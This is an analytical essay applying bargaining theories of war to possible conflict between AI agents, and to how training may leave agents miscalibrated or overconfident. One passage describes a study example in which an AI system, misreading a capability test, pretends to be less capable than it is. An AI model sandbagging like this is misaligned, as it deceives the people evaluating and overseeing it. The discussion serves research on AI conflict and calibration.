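# Miscalibrated beliefs about rival AI systems' capabilities and resolve

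## How beliefs about strength and resolve lead to settlement or conflict

Two parties that want the same thing can fight over it or agree on how to divide it. In political science and economics, one standard explanation of wars and lawsuits is that at least one side was wrong about who would win or about how much the other side would endure before giving way. AI safety researchers have applied the same explanation to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by planning and acting with little human supervision. Two agents that have different goals and can harm each other are in much the same position as two states in a border dispute, and they could end up fighting for the same reasons.

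An agent's strength is its actual chance of winning if the two sides fight the dispute out. Its capabilities are the resources and skills that produce this chance, such as weapons, money and the ability to break into computers. Its resolve is how much loss it will accept before it gives way, which depends on how it values the prize against the losses from fighting. An agent can be strong without being resolved, or resolved without being strong. For example, a small state defending its capital may have little strength but a great deal of resolve.

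### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

Writers on AI have borrowed their version of the theory from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why wars recur even though they are costly. Fearon argues that an explanation of war between rational parties must show what kept them from striking a bargain beforehand. He thinks the common explanation, that each side expects to gain more from the war than it will lose, is not enough, because both sides would still have done better to agree to the same outcome without the costs of fighting.

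In his example, two people bargain over $100. Either can break off and fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives both people more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. One person's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70, and the width of that range, $40, equals the combined cost of fighting.

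Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that one side would win, even if neither side knows it. The parties must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all of it. And the prize must be divisible, or the parties must have a substitute for dividing it, such as side payments or a lottery. Fearon reports that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, since a lottery would settle the dispute if the loser would honour it. None of these assumptions looks very demanding, which is why it is puzzling that parties fight instead of settling.

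### When a deal exists

Two agents, A and B, each want as much as possible of a prize worth 1. A believes it would win a fight with probability p_A, and B believes it would win with probability p_B. The winner takes the whole prize. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, both measured as fractions of the prize.

From a fight, A expects p_A − c_A. It will therefore accept a share x only if

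x ≥ p_A − c_A.

B gets the remainder, 1 − x, and expects p_B − c_B from a fight. So B agrees only if 1 − x ≥ p_B − c_B, which is the same as

x ≤ 1 − p_B + c_B.

The shares that meet both conditions make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to a fight, given what each believes. (At the very ends of the range one side is indifferent, and the examples below assume that an indifferent agent settles.) There is something in the range only if its lower end does not lie above its upper end, and rearranging that requirement gives

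p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B.

When both sides know the true odds, p_A and p_B add up to 1, so the condition holds for any positive costs. This is Fearon's central result, which he writes with a single shared probability p and a range from p − c_A to p + c_B. He says of disagreement only that estimates adding up to more than 1 will shrink the range and could eliminate it, but the exact threshold follows from his set-up.

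The inequality implies that the width of the range equals the sum of the two costs minus the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than one (an excess that writers on war call mutual optimism). The costs of fighting therefore leave some room for error, but when they are low, small mistakes are enough to rule out peace. The estimates affect the width only through their sum. If B overrates its chances by 0.3 and A underrates its own by 0.3, the range is as wide as it would be between two perfectly informed agents, but it shifts in B's favor. Evidence that one agent overestimates itself is therefore not enough to predict a fight without knowing what its opponent believes.

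The cost terms also express resolve. They measure the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize, so a lower cost means higher resolve. Suppose a fight would destroy equipment worth 10 to A. If A values the prize at 100, its cost is 0.1. If A values the prize at only 20, the same damage counts as 0.5, and A will concede far more to avoid it. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

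### A wrong belief about strength

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If both know this, A insists on a share of at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B will concede at most 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore acceptable to both.

Now suppose B believes its chance of winning is 0.7, while A still has the odds right. B expects 0.6 from a fight, so it will not let A have more than 0.4, but A will not take less than 0.5. No split is acceptable to both, so they fight. (In the inequality, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, which is above the limit of 1.2.) On average, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3. A peaceful split of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given each of them 0.1 more, so A loses as much as B even though A made no mistake.

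If B believes its chance of winning is 0.6, there is still one division that both would accept, with A taking exactly 0.5. B can therefore overrate its chance by up to 0.2, the sum of the two costs, before peace becomes impossible. If the costs were 0.02 each, B could overrate its chance by only 0.04. Few people would claim to know the odds of an untried contest to within four percentage points, and it is not obvious that an AI system would find this easy.

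Fearon's historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If we read "almost certainly" as 0.9, the estimates add up to 1.4, so peace would have required the two sides' combined costs of war to be at least 0.4 of the value at stake. Much of the disagreement came from information that only Japan had. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Russia's error about strength also contributed to an error about resolve. The Tsar and his advisers refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria largely because they believed that such a weak opponent would not dare to attack.

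### A wrong belief about resolve

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that states that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to go to war. Fearon shows that this agreement is not enough to prevent war, and the example above can be adapted to show why.

Both agents now know that A would win with probability 0.6. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by 0.1, but A thinks it would reduce it by 0.3. A makes a demand that B can only accept or fight over. A thinks B would accept any demand up to 0.9, so it asks for 0.85 to leave a margin. B would keep 0.15 by accepting and expects 0.3 from a fight, so it fights, as it would over any demand above 0.7. A's expected payoff is then 0.5, but B would have accepted a demand for 0.7. Unlike when B exaggerated its own strength, there were divisions that both agents would have accepted, but A demanded too much.

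A can risk a fight without holding a false belief. Suppose A knows only that B's cost is either 0.3 or 0.1, and puts probability q on the higher figure. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 when B's cost is high and a fight worth 0.5 to A when it is low, for an average of 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). That exceeds 0.7 whenever q is above one half. If q is 60%, A will therefore make the larger demand and expect a fight in four cases out of ten, even though its estimate may be exactly right. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A cannot find out B's cost and A's own costs are not too large.

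The gamble is worse for A if it overestimates q. Suppose A still puts q at 60%, but only 20% of its opponents have the high cost. A then fights 80% of the time and averages 0.58, less than the 0.7 it could have had without risk.

In both versions, whether there is a fight depends on which kind of opponent A faces, which A cannot observe. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, drew on this feature of the theory to argue that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, we can learn at most how often an agent would fight over many disputes from its beliefs. This is a limitation for historians, but the frequency may be what people most want to know when deciding whether to deploy a system that will take part in many disputes.

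Fearon argues that A cannot learn B's resolve just by asking, because B has a reason to exaggerate. If B loses nothing by making threats, it will make the same ones whether war would harm it a lot or a little, because a threat brings a better offer either way. A therefore learns nothing from hearing them. Fearon uses this to explain why German leaders in July 1914 did not simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister did tell the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

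A threat is more credible if a state with little resolve would be unwilling to make it, as with mobilising an army. But such moves also create a risk of war, and Fearon concludes that costly signals will not in general remove that risk and may even increase it.

### From states to AI systems

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, apply Fearon's account to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities. They assume these systems maximise expected utility and ask how they could reach an outcome that all of them like less than some available alternative. One cause they list is that agents have private information about their willingness or ability to fight and lack the means or incentive to disclose it. Another is inability to commit. Two agents may both prefer a settlement and still fight because one cannot credibly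 promise to keep it, for instance when it expects to be much stronger next year. Agents may also make incompatible commitments, each binding itself in advance to reject any division outside a set it has chosen. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, adds that systems from separate developers could have clashing standards of this sort built in.

Better beliefs about strength and resolve would do little to solve either of the last two problems. Clifton and colleagues argue informally that their full list is complete for rational agents, except for a few implausible cases. They also think AGIs might be much better than states at disclosing private information in a form a rival could check, which they consider a reason for optimism, with several reservations.

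Clifton and colleagues add that some agents might have what they call conflict-prone preferences. A spiteful agent, for example, values harm to its opponent, which partly offsets its own losses in a fight, so its c in the notation above is smaller. They suggest that training could produce such preferences, say by rewarding an agent for its score relative to others. Spite need not cause a fight by itself, but it narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. An overestimate that would still leave two ordinary agents room to settle could therefore leave two spiteful ones with none.

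In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the fullest argument that wrong beliefs would be common. He begins with reasons why an AI system's strength is hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The fighting might take place over information and networks, where there is little history to learn from, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in circumstances that differ from their training. He then concedes, rightly, that this does not show that the two sides would disagree. If the outcome is equally hard for both to predict, they may well arrive at similar odds.

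He therefore needs further reasons why the two sides would disagree about their chances of winning, and he offers three. AIs and humans may analyse the same data in very different ways. Each side has an incentive to bluff, and bluffs work better when there is already so much uncertainty. Many people may also be unable to take an AI seriously as an adversary, and will in effect put their own chance of winning at 1. If they do, and conflict costs each side 0.1, a deal exists only if the AI rates its own chance at 0.2 or less.

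Only some of Goldstein's arguments clearly apply when both parties are AI systems. Human complacency is no longer a factor, but the parties still lack a track record and have an incentive to bluff. It is less clear whether the argument from different ways of reasoning applies, since two systems with similar training might analyse evidence far more alike than a human and a machine would. Goldstein's case is also qualitative. He does not estimate how far apart the two sides' odds would be, although under the inequality the size of that gap relative to the costs determines whether a deal exists.

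In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list information asymmetries among seven factors that could make dealings between AI systems go wrong. They describe the trade-off A faced above, in which asking for more raises the risk of refusal. They write that general progress in AI may not remove the problem by default, because it comes from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. In a footnote on military uses, however, they allow that AI systems, if suitably robust, could be better than human decision-makers at avoiding needless escalation, partly because they could give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty (things given a 70% chance would happen about 70% of the time).

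The two remarks are compatible, as A's gamble over B's cost shows. If only 20% of opponents have the high cost, a well-calibrated A asks for 0.7 and never fights, while an A that believes 60% have it makes the larger demand and fights most of them. But if 60% do have the high cost, a well-calibrated A also makes the larger demand, and fights 40% of the time.

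## Miscalibration, private information and differing priors

If two agents each put their own chance of winning a fight at more than a half, they cannot both be right, but neither has necessarily reasoned badly. They may have different evidence or different priors, which are the beliefs an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Or one of them may have made a mistake.

Suppose A and B are AI systems that could fight for control of a computer network, and B is surprisingly confident of winning. B may have found a flaw in A's defences that A has not. Both may have studied the same hundred past intrusions, but B started with a stronger belief that attackers usually succeed. Or B may remember its successes in training exercises and forget its failures. In the first case, B could end the disagreement by showing A the flaw. A disagreement over priors is harder to resolve because A and B already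 have the same evidence. Exchanging evidence will also not help much if B keeps forgetting its failures.

Even two perfectly calibrated agents can disagree about who would win. Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrate this with a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War*. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look at it in private, and the higher roll wins. If Alice rolls a 5, she beats four of Bob's six possible rolls, so she puts her chance of winning at two in three. Her estimate is calibrated, because over many games she will win two-thirds of the time when she rolls a 5. But if Bob has also rolled a 5, he too puts his chance of winning at two in three.

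### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) pointed out that psychologists had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A coding agent that expects to finish 80% of its tasks but finishes 50% overestimates itself. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a negotiating agent thinks it would outperform nine rivals in ten but is only average. Overprecision is being too certain that one's estimate is right. If an AI system estimates how long it would need to break into each of several networks, and gives a range of times for each that it is 90% sure of, it is overprecise if only half of the ranges contain the true time. This is so even if its guesses are too high as often as they are too low.

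An agent's chance of winning depends on its rival's abilities as well as its own. An agent that overrates both its own hacking skill and its rival's by a fifth may still estimate the odds of a contest about right. An agent that judges its own skill accurately may overestimate its chance of winning because it underrates its rival. Overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, is therefore more directly relevant to conflict than overestimating one's own skill. Comparing a model's predicted score on a set of problems with its actual score can show whether it overestimates itself, but not whether it overplaces itself.

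Overprecision can cause harm later by slowing learning. If B refuses a demand that A was sure B would accept, A should suspect that it has misjudged B. If A is overprecise, it will revise its view too little and may keep making demands that B is certain to refuse.

### Why agents with a common prior should agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that private information alone cannot sustain an open disagreement. If two agents have the same prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

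If Alice truthfully tells Bob in the dice game that she puts her chance of winning at two in three, he knows she rolled a 5, because no other roll gives that figure. If he also rolled a 5, he knows they have tied, and once he says so, Alice knows it too. They now agree, although neither has shown the other a die. Most estimates reveal less, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that agents with a common prior who keep telling each other their estimates will eventually agree. In *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians*, Liang (2016) finds this result hard to reconcile with how often people disagree in public.

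Aumann's proof averages each agent's estimate of an event's probability over all the situations that the agents' common knowledge leaves open. A's estimate is the same number, a, in every one of these situations, so the event's average probability across them is a. The same reasoning for B gives an average of b. Both agents are averaging over the same situations, and a common prior means that they give each situation the same weight, so a and b must be equal. If their priors differ, the weights differ and the proof fails. It also fails if the agents do not know each other's real estimates, and rivals who are bargaining have good reasons to misstate them.

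### Whether mutual optimism can cause a war

If the same reasoning applied to war, rational agents with a common prior would never fight merely because both were optimistic. Fey and Ramsay argue that it does apply, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, and they play only if both agree to, each paying a small fee. A naive player would agree to play with a 4 or better. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or better, Alice cannot win with a 4. She should play only with a 5 or better, and so should Bob, but then a 5 cannot win either. That leaves a 6, which can only tie with another 6, and a tie is not worth the fee. Two rational players will therefore never play, however good their rolls. Fey and Ramsay think a state should reason the same way about an enemy that is willing to fight it.

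They prove that no equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own) leads to war if the following conditions hold:

- The two sides share a prior.
- Each side draws the correct inferences from its own information.
- Both sides know when they are about to go to war.
- War costs more than negotiation.
- Either side can avoid war by choosing to negotiate, even if the other stands firm.
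- The terms they would negotiate do not depend on how they behave during the crisis.

The condition about correct inferences is stronger than necessary. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if the two sides sometimes ignore bad news or fail to notice that a warning they should have received never came. It may not hold if their priors differ.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar mainly criticize the assumption that either side can avoid war by itself by choosing to negotiate. In their example, neither side is uncertain about anything. A and B are equally likely to win a war, and each would suffer losses worth a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth a quarter of the prize to each. Negotiation would give A four-fifths and B one-fifth. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions A can choose to negotiate and B must accept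 the result. Peace in this example therefore has nothing to do with what the two sides believe. I think this objection succeeds, since a party that can attack does not normally need the other side's consent.

Slantchev and Tarar's own model resembles a gamble over a rival's resolve, except that A is now unsure of B's strength. A makes an offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B wins with probability p_h if it is strong and p_w if it is weak. A can make a generous offer that either type would accept, or a low one that only a weak B would accept. It does better with the low offer unless it puts the probability that B is strong above

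k = (p_h − p_w) / (p_h − p_w + c_A + c_B).

If p_h is 0.75, p_w is 0.25 and fighting costs each side 0.1, a strong B needs at least 0.65 of the prize and a weak B needs at least 0.15. A makes the low offer if it puts the probability that B is strong below the threshold k, which is about 71% here. If A puts that probability at 40%, it will make the low offer, and a strong B will fight. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when its belief is below the threshold, and B optimistic when it is strong. In their model, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic.

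Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this kind. Once B refuses, A knows that B is strong. Fighting is worth only 0.15 to A, so it would now rather concede 0.65 and keep 0.35. It fights only because the model does not let it make a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A's optimism can survive a refusal. Suppose B is equally likely to have a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning. A starts with an offer that only the weakest type would accept. If B refuses and A can make one more offer, A will offer enough to satisfy the middle type but not the strongest, which will still fight. They also show that if A could always reopen talks after B had decided to attack, A would never have to concede anything, and B would be stuck with the status quo however strong it was.

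Slantchev and Tarar add that war differs from a bet. In the dice game, Bob's willingness to play is good evidence that he has a high roll, because he would gain nothing by pretending. In a crisis, a weak B has an incentive to bluff, as Fearon described, so A cannot easily infer B's strength from its behaviour. Aumann's theorem does imply that rivals with a common prior would stop disagreeing if they could make their estimates credible, so Slantchev and Tarar go too far when they conclude that it has no implications for the mutual optimism explanation of war.

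Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, drop the assumption that either side can impose peace, but they reject Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism. They point out that A is optimistic in that model only about whether B will accept its offer. They define mutual optimism as a situation where no division of the prize would satisfy both sides, given what each believes. With the numbers above, war can occur without mutual optimism in this sense. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is strong. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4, while a strong B puts its chance at 0.75. These add up to 1.15, which is below the limit of 1.2, so some divisions would satisfy both. But 70% is just below the threshold k, so A makes the low offer and a strong B fights.

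The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as mutual optimism. Both sides accept that private information can lead rational parties to fight when either can attack on its own, as two hostile AI systems probably could. The 2007 theorem therefore offers little reassurance about such systems. But Fey and Ramsay are right that the sum of the two estimates does not fully explain why parties fight.

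### Different priors without irrationality

Liang studies players who see the same data but use different rules to learn from it. If all the rules lead to the truth at similar enough speeds, the players end up agreeing. With little data, they can still disagree widely, especially if the data are complex or the rules are very different.

This can be slow. Suppose A and B have each won half of a series of trial contests that both observed, but each started out as confident as if it had already won eight out of ten. After ten trials, each puts its chance of winning at (8 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 0.65. The two estimates add up to 1.3, so if fighting costs each side 0.1, no deal is possible. A deal becomes possible only after 20 trials. If fighting costs each side only 0.02, it takes 140 trials, and few rivals will ever have that many.

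An unusual prior can be hard to distinguish from bad reasoning. Fey and Ramsay prove that any game in which players share a prior but process information imperfectly is strategically equivalent to one in which they process it perfectly but have different priors, and vice versa. They call the choice between the two descriptions "largely one of taste". If an AI system keeps starting fights that it loses, we may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone which description is correct.

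More data may not resolve a disagreement if they show how well a group performs but not which members perform best. *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026) considers agents in this position. In its example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. Both know that one has an 80% chance of low production costs and the other a 20% chance, but no data show which is which. Each can therefore believe that it is probably the better firm without contradicting any evidence. If both believe this, they enter too readily and together earn less than they would if they agreed about the odds. The paper cites an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) in which most subjects expected to make a profit themselves, while correctly predicting that the industry would make a loss overall.

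The same thing could happen before a fight. Suppose A and B know that one of them would win 80% of the time, but not which one. If each is 90% sure that it is the stronger, each puts its chance of winning at 0.74 (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If fighting costs each of them 0.1 and they are equally confident, they can settle only if each is at most about two-thirds sure that it is the stronger.

Al-Najjar and Uhlig stress that no outsider can say which agent is wrong. This is true of a single pair, but someone who deployed thousands of such agents would find that those 90% sure of being the stronger were right only half the time, which is miscalibration. The argument also depends on the records being anonymous, so it fits new systems with no history against each other better than systems with published results on the same tests.

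Clifton describes a related difficulty for AI systems from separate developers, which he calls the prior selection problem. Game theorists usually assume that players share a prior over each other's private information. Clifton sees no reason to expect separately built systems to share a prior unless their developers coordinate, since there may be many reasonable priors.

His main example is a threat. In a numerical version, A threatens to do damage worth 10 to B unless B hands over resources worth 3. B does not know whether A can bind itself to carry out the threat, and will give in if it thinks the probability that A can is above 0.3. A's prior is 0.4 and it assumes B's is the same, so it expects B to give in, and binds itself. But B's prior is 0.2, so it expects to lose only 2 by refusing. B refuses, A carries out the threat, and B loses 10 while A gains nothing. If they had shared a prior,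 either B would have given in or A would not have made the threat.

Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems should form priors from evidence available to both, at least for the highest-stakes encounters. Averaging the priors that the systems report would not be enough, because B would gain by understating its own.

The threat would also have been harmless if A had known B's prior. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) provides a way to represent this kind of error. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a chart of what each agent can observe, what it can decide and what it stands to gain. In the standard version, all the agents share one correct chart. Foxabbott and colleagues let each agent have its own chart and its own beliefs about the others' charts, without requiring a common prior.

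In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its abilities, which the human can already see. The system wrongly believes that the human cannot see them and is checking for dangerous capabilities. A highly capable system therefore pretends not to be, and the human, who would have deployed an honest system, rejects it. Both do worse than if the system had understood the test. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the usual equilibrium concept fits such cases badly because it allows the system to expect the human to act in ways that would make no sense given what the system thinks the human believes. They instead limit how deeply agents reason about each other and work out the best response at each level.

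This work is purely formal, so it cannot show how often real systems misjudge each other's beliefs. But such a mistake could cause a fight even between agents that agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B both correctly believe that A would win with probability 0.6, but A thinks B believes its own chance is only 0.2. A may then offer B too little to avoid a fight, as it would if it underestimated B's resolve.

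### Which errors lead to a fight

If A and B know each other's estimates, a settlement is possible whenever those estimates agree, even if both are badly wrong. In the following cases, A's true chance of winning is 0.6, B's is 0.4, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| What the agents believe | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Shares for A that both would accept |
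|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Both overrate A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| A overrates itself, B is right | 0.9 | 0.4 | None |
| A underrates itself, B is right | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

When both overrate A, they can settle as easily as if both were right, but the terms are bad for B, which gets at most 0.2 when a fight would be worth 0.3 to it. If B's developer then corrects B's estimate but nobody corrects A's, B will no longer accept less than 0.3, A will still insist on at least 0.8, and they will fight. B gains a little on average, while A drops from at least 0.8 to 0.5. A developer that improves only its own system's calibration can therefore cause a war, and may even benefit from it.

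If A underrates itself, the range of possible settlements widens instead of narrowing, and A can be exploited. If B makes the offer and knows how A sees its chances, B can offer A only 0.2, and A will accept although a fight would be worth 0.5 to it. A can also lose out when it makes the offers. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, if A is 80% sure that B is strong, it offers B 0.65 every time, even though a weak B would have accepted 0.15. Rivals that learned that A underrates itself would also have a reason to threaten it more often.

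Fey and Ramsay construct a case in which two sides still go to war although neither initially expected war to leave it better off than peace. Either side, A or B, can attack, and if neither does, each keeps half of the prize. A's decision affects whether there is a war only if B does not attack. B's restraint would suggest that B is weak, so A can come to favour attacking despite its initial pessimism. The peace terms in this example are fixed, and A might have less reason to attack if it could ask for a slightly larger share instead.

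## Why training could make an agent overestimate itself

An AI system's beliefs about its own chances come largely from its training. Random errors would make an agent underrate itself about as often as it overrated itself, but several features of training may push these beliefs upward. Many reward schemes reward right answers without penalising confident mistakes. Some learning methods select the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. Competition can favour agents that overrate themselves, and an agent that practises only against copies of itself may never meet the opponents that would beat it. The evidence on rewards comes mostly from language models, and the evidence on noisy estimates and self-play comes from programs that play games. The argument about competition rests on mathematical models.

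### Rewards that charge nothing for confident mistakes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Guessing is still better if the chance is only 1%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

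Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs one point, and the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points and the same guess loses six on average.

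An agent that fights for control of a computer network could learn to take long shots, like an exam-taker who guesses because wrong answers lose no points. If it earns a point for taking control and nothing otherwise, it should attack even with a 1% chance of success. It may judge that chance correctly and still attack, because its training doesn't penalize defeat. Its rival therefore faces an opponent with very high resolve. To show that rewards cause overestimation, we need evidence that they also distort the probabilities an agent gives.

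Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, seems to produce fairly accurate probabilities. The training penalty for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model gave too much probability to the responses it favoured, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training should make such an easy correction. Consistent with this argument, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

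Developers often base the rewards on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested models trained this way on multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's confidence and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the calibration error, was between 14 and 20 percentage points. They attribute this to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched human preferences would favour it 70% of the time, but preference training tends to push the figure well above that. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option whether or not it is right.

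Preference training may also reward models for sounding sure. It commonly uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models the same answer twice, once with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and once with a confidence of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident version higher, even when the answer was bad.

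It is less clear that preference training is the main cause of miscalibration. Leng and colleagues conclude that it worsens calibration, but in their results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to an earlier step, instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, and reports that preference training added little further harm. The harm also seems reversible. When Xiao and colleagues trained their models further on questions with known answers, calibration error dropped to between 2 and 7 points.

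Developers also teach models to reason by rewarding them only for correct final answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The questions required it to combine facts from two paragraphs, and for many of them one or both paragraphs were missing. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model got no better at noticing its mistakes. The calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but a model with 63% accuracy would get 0.37 by claiming to be certain every time. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which is again about what constant certainty would produce.

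The model was badly calibrated even before this training, although GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining. But the two tests measured different things. OpenAI used the probabilities GPT-4 gave each answer option, while Damani and colleagues asked their model to write its confidence as a number.

Damani and colleagues then added a Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. A model that states a confidence of q still earns a point for a right answer, but it loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points if it claims to be certain, and 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 if it says 30%. A model with probability p of being right does best by stating p, which earns it p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by looking for answers that are more likely to be right.

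The model trained with this reward was about as accurate as the other one, at 62%, but its calibration error was only 0.03. On the six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, about half of what it was before any reward training but still large. Calibration on one kind of question therefore carried over only partly to others. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

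Such a reward can backfire if the Brier penalty is too large. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the penalty counts double. If a model has probability p of being correct and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between zero and one half. The model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence, for a reward of zero. In one of the paper's experiments, a three-billion-parameter model trained with this reward answered only 10% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 21% when it was rewarded only for correctness.

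Tan and colleagues' analysis also weakens the theoretical case against ordinary rewards. These give a model a point for a right answer whatever confidence it states, so it has no incentive to overstate or understate its confidence. Yet in their experiments with small models, those trained on this reward were generally the most overconfident, while those trained with the Brier score at its normal weight tended to be well calibrated. Plausibly, the models start out overconfident and ordinary rewards do nothing to correct this.

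Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with known answers, so it measures overestimation, not overplacement. Language models also seem to overrate themselves against opponents. In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models put their chance of winning a debate at 73% on average, when the true average had to be 50%. Training with a Brier score could in principle make these estimates accurate too, but it would require many contests with known results. Developers can stage debates and simulated break-ins, but they can hardly stage real conflicts between advanced AI systems.

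### Trusting the highest estimate

Suppose an agent is considering two plans of attack. Each would succeed half the time, but the agent does not know this, so it simulates both. The simulations are noisy, and for each plan they are equally likely to give a 40% or a 60% chance of success. The agent picks the plan with the higher figure and takes that figure as its chance of winning. At least one plan gets 60% in three cases out of four, so the agent's estimate averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. The simulations are right on average, but the agent's estimate is too high because it tends to choose a plan whose chances were overestimated.

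More options make the overestimate worse. With ten such plans, the highest estimate is 60% in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. If two evenly matched agents both plan this way, their estimated chances of winning will almost always add up to 1.2. If fighting costs each of them 0.1 of the prize, the only division both would accept is an even split. If the simulations were off by 15 points instead of 10, no division would be acceptable to both.

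An agent often knows the value of a settlement in advance but has to estimate the value of a fight. The bias then makes only fighting look better. The bias would matter less if it inflated every option equally, because the agent would still make the same choice.

Researchers know this problem, called maximisation bias, from Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns a value for each action in each situation. After every action, the agent moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next situation. Because the agent uses the highest estimate, its values tend to be too high, and the error spreads back to earlier situations as it learns.

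*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes keeping two sets of estimates that come from separate experience. The agent uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example, the agent would pick the plan that did best in its first simulations, then run new ones to estimate that plan's chances. A plan that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, so the second estimate averages the correct value of 0.5.

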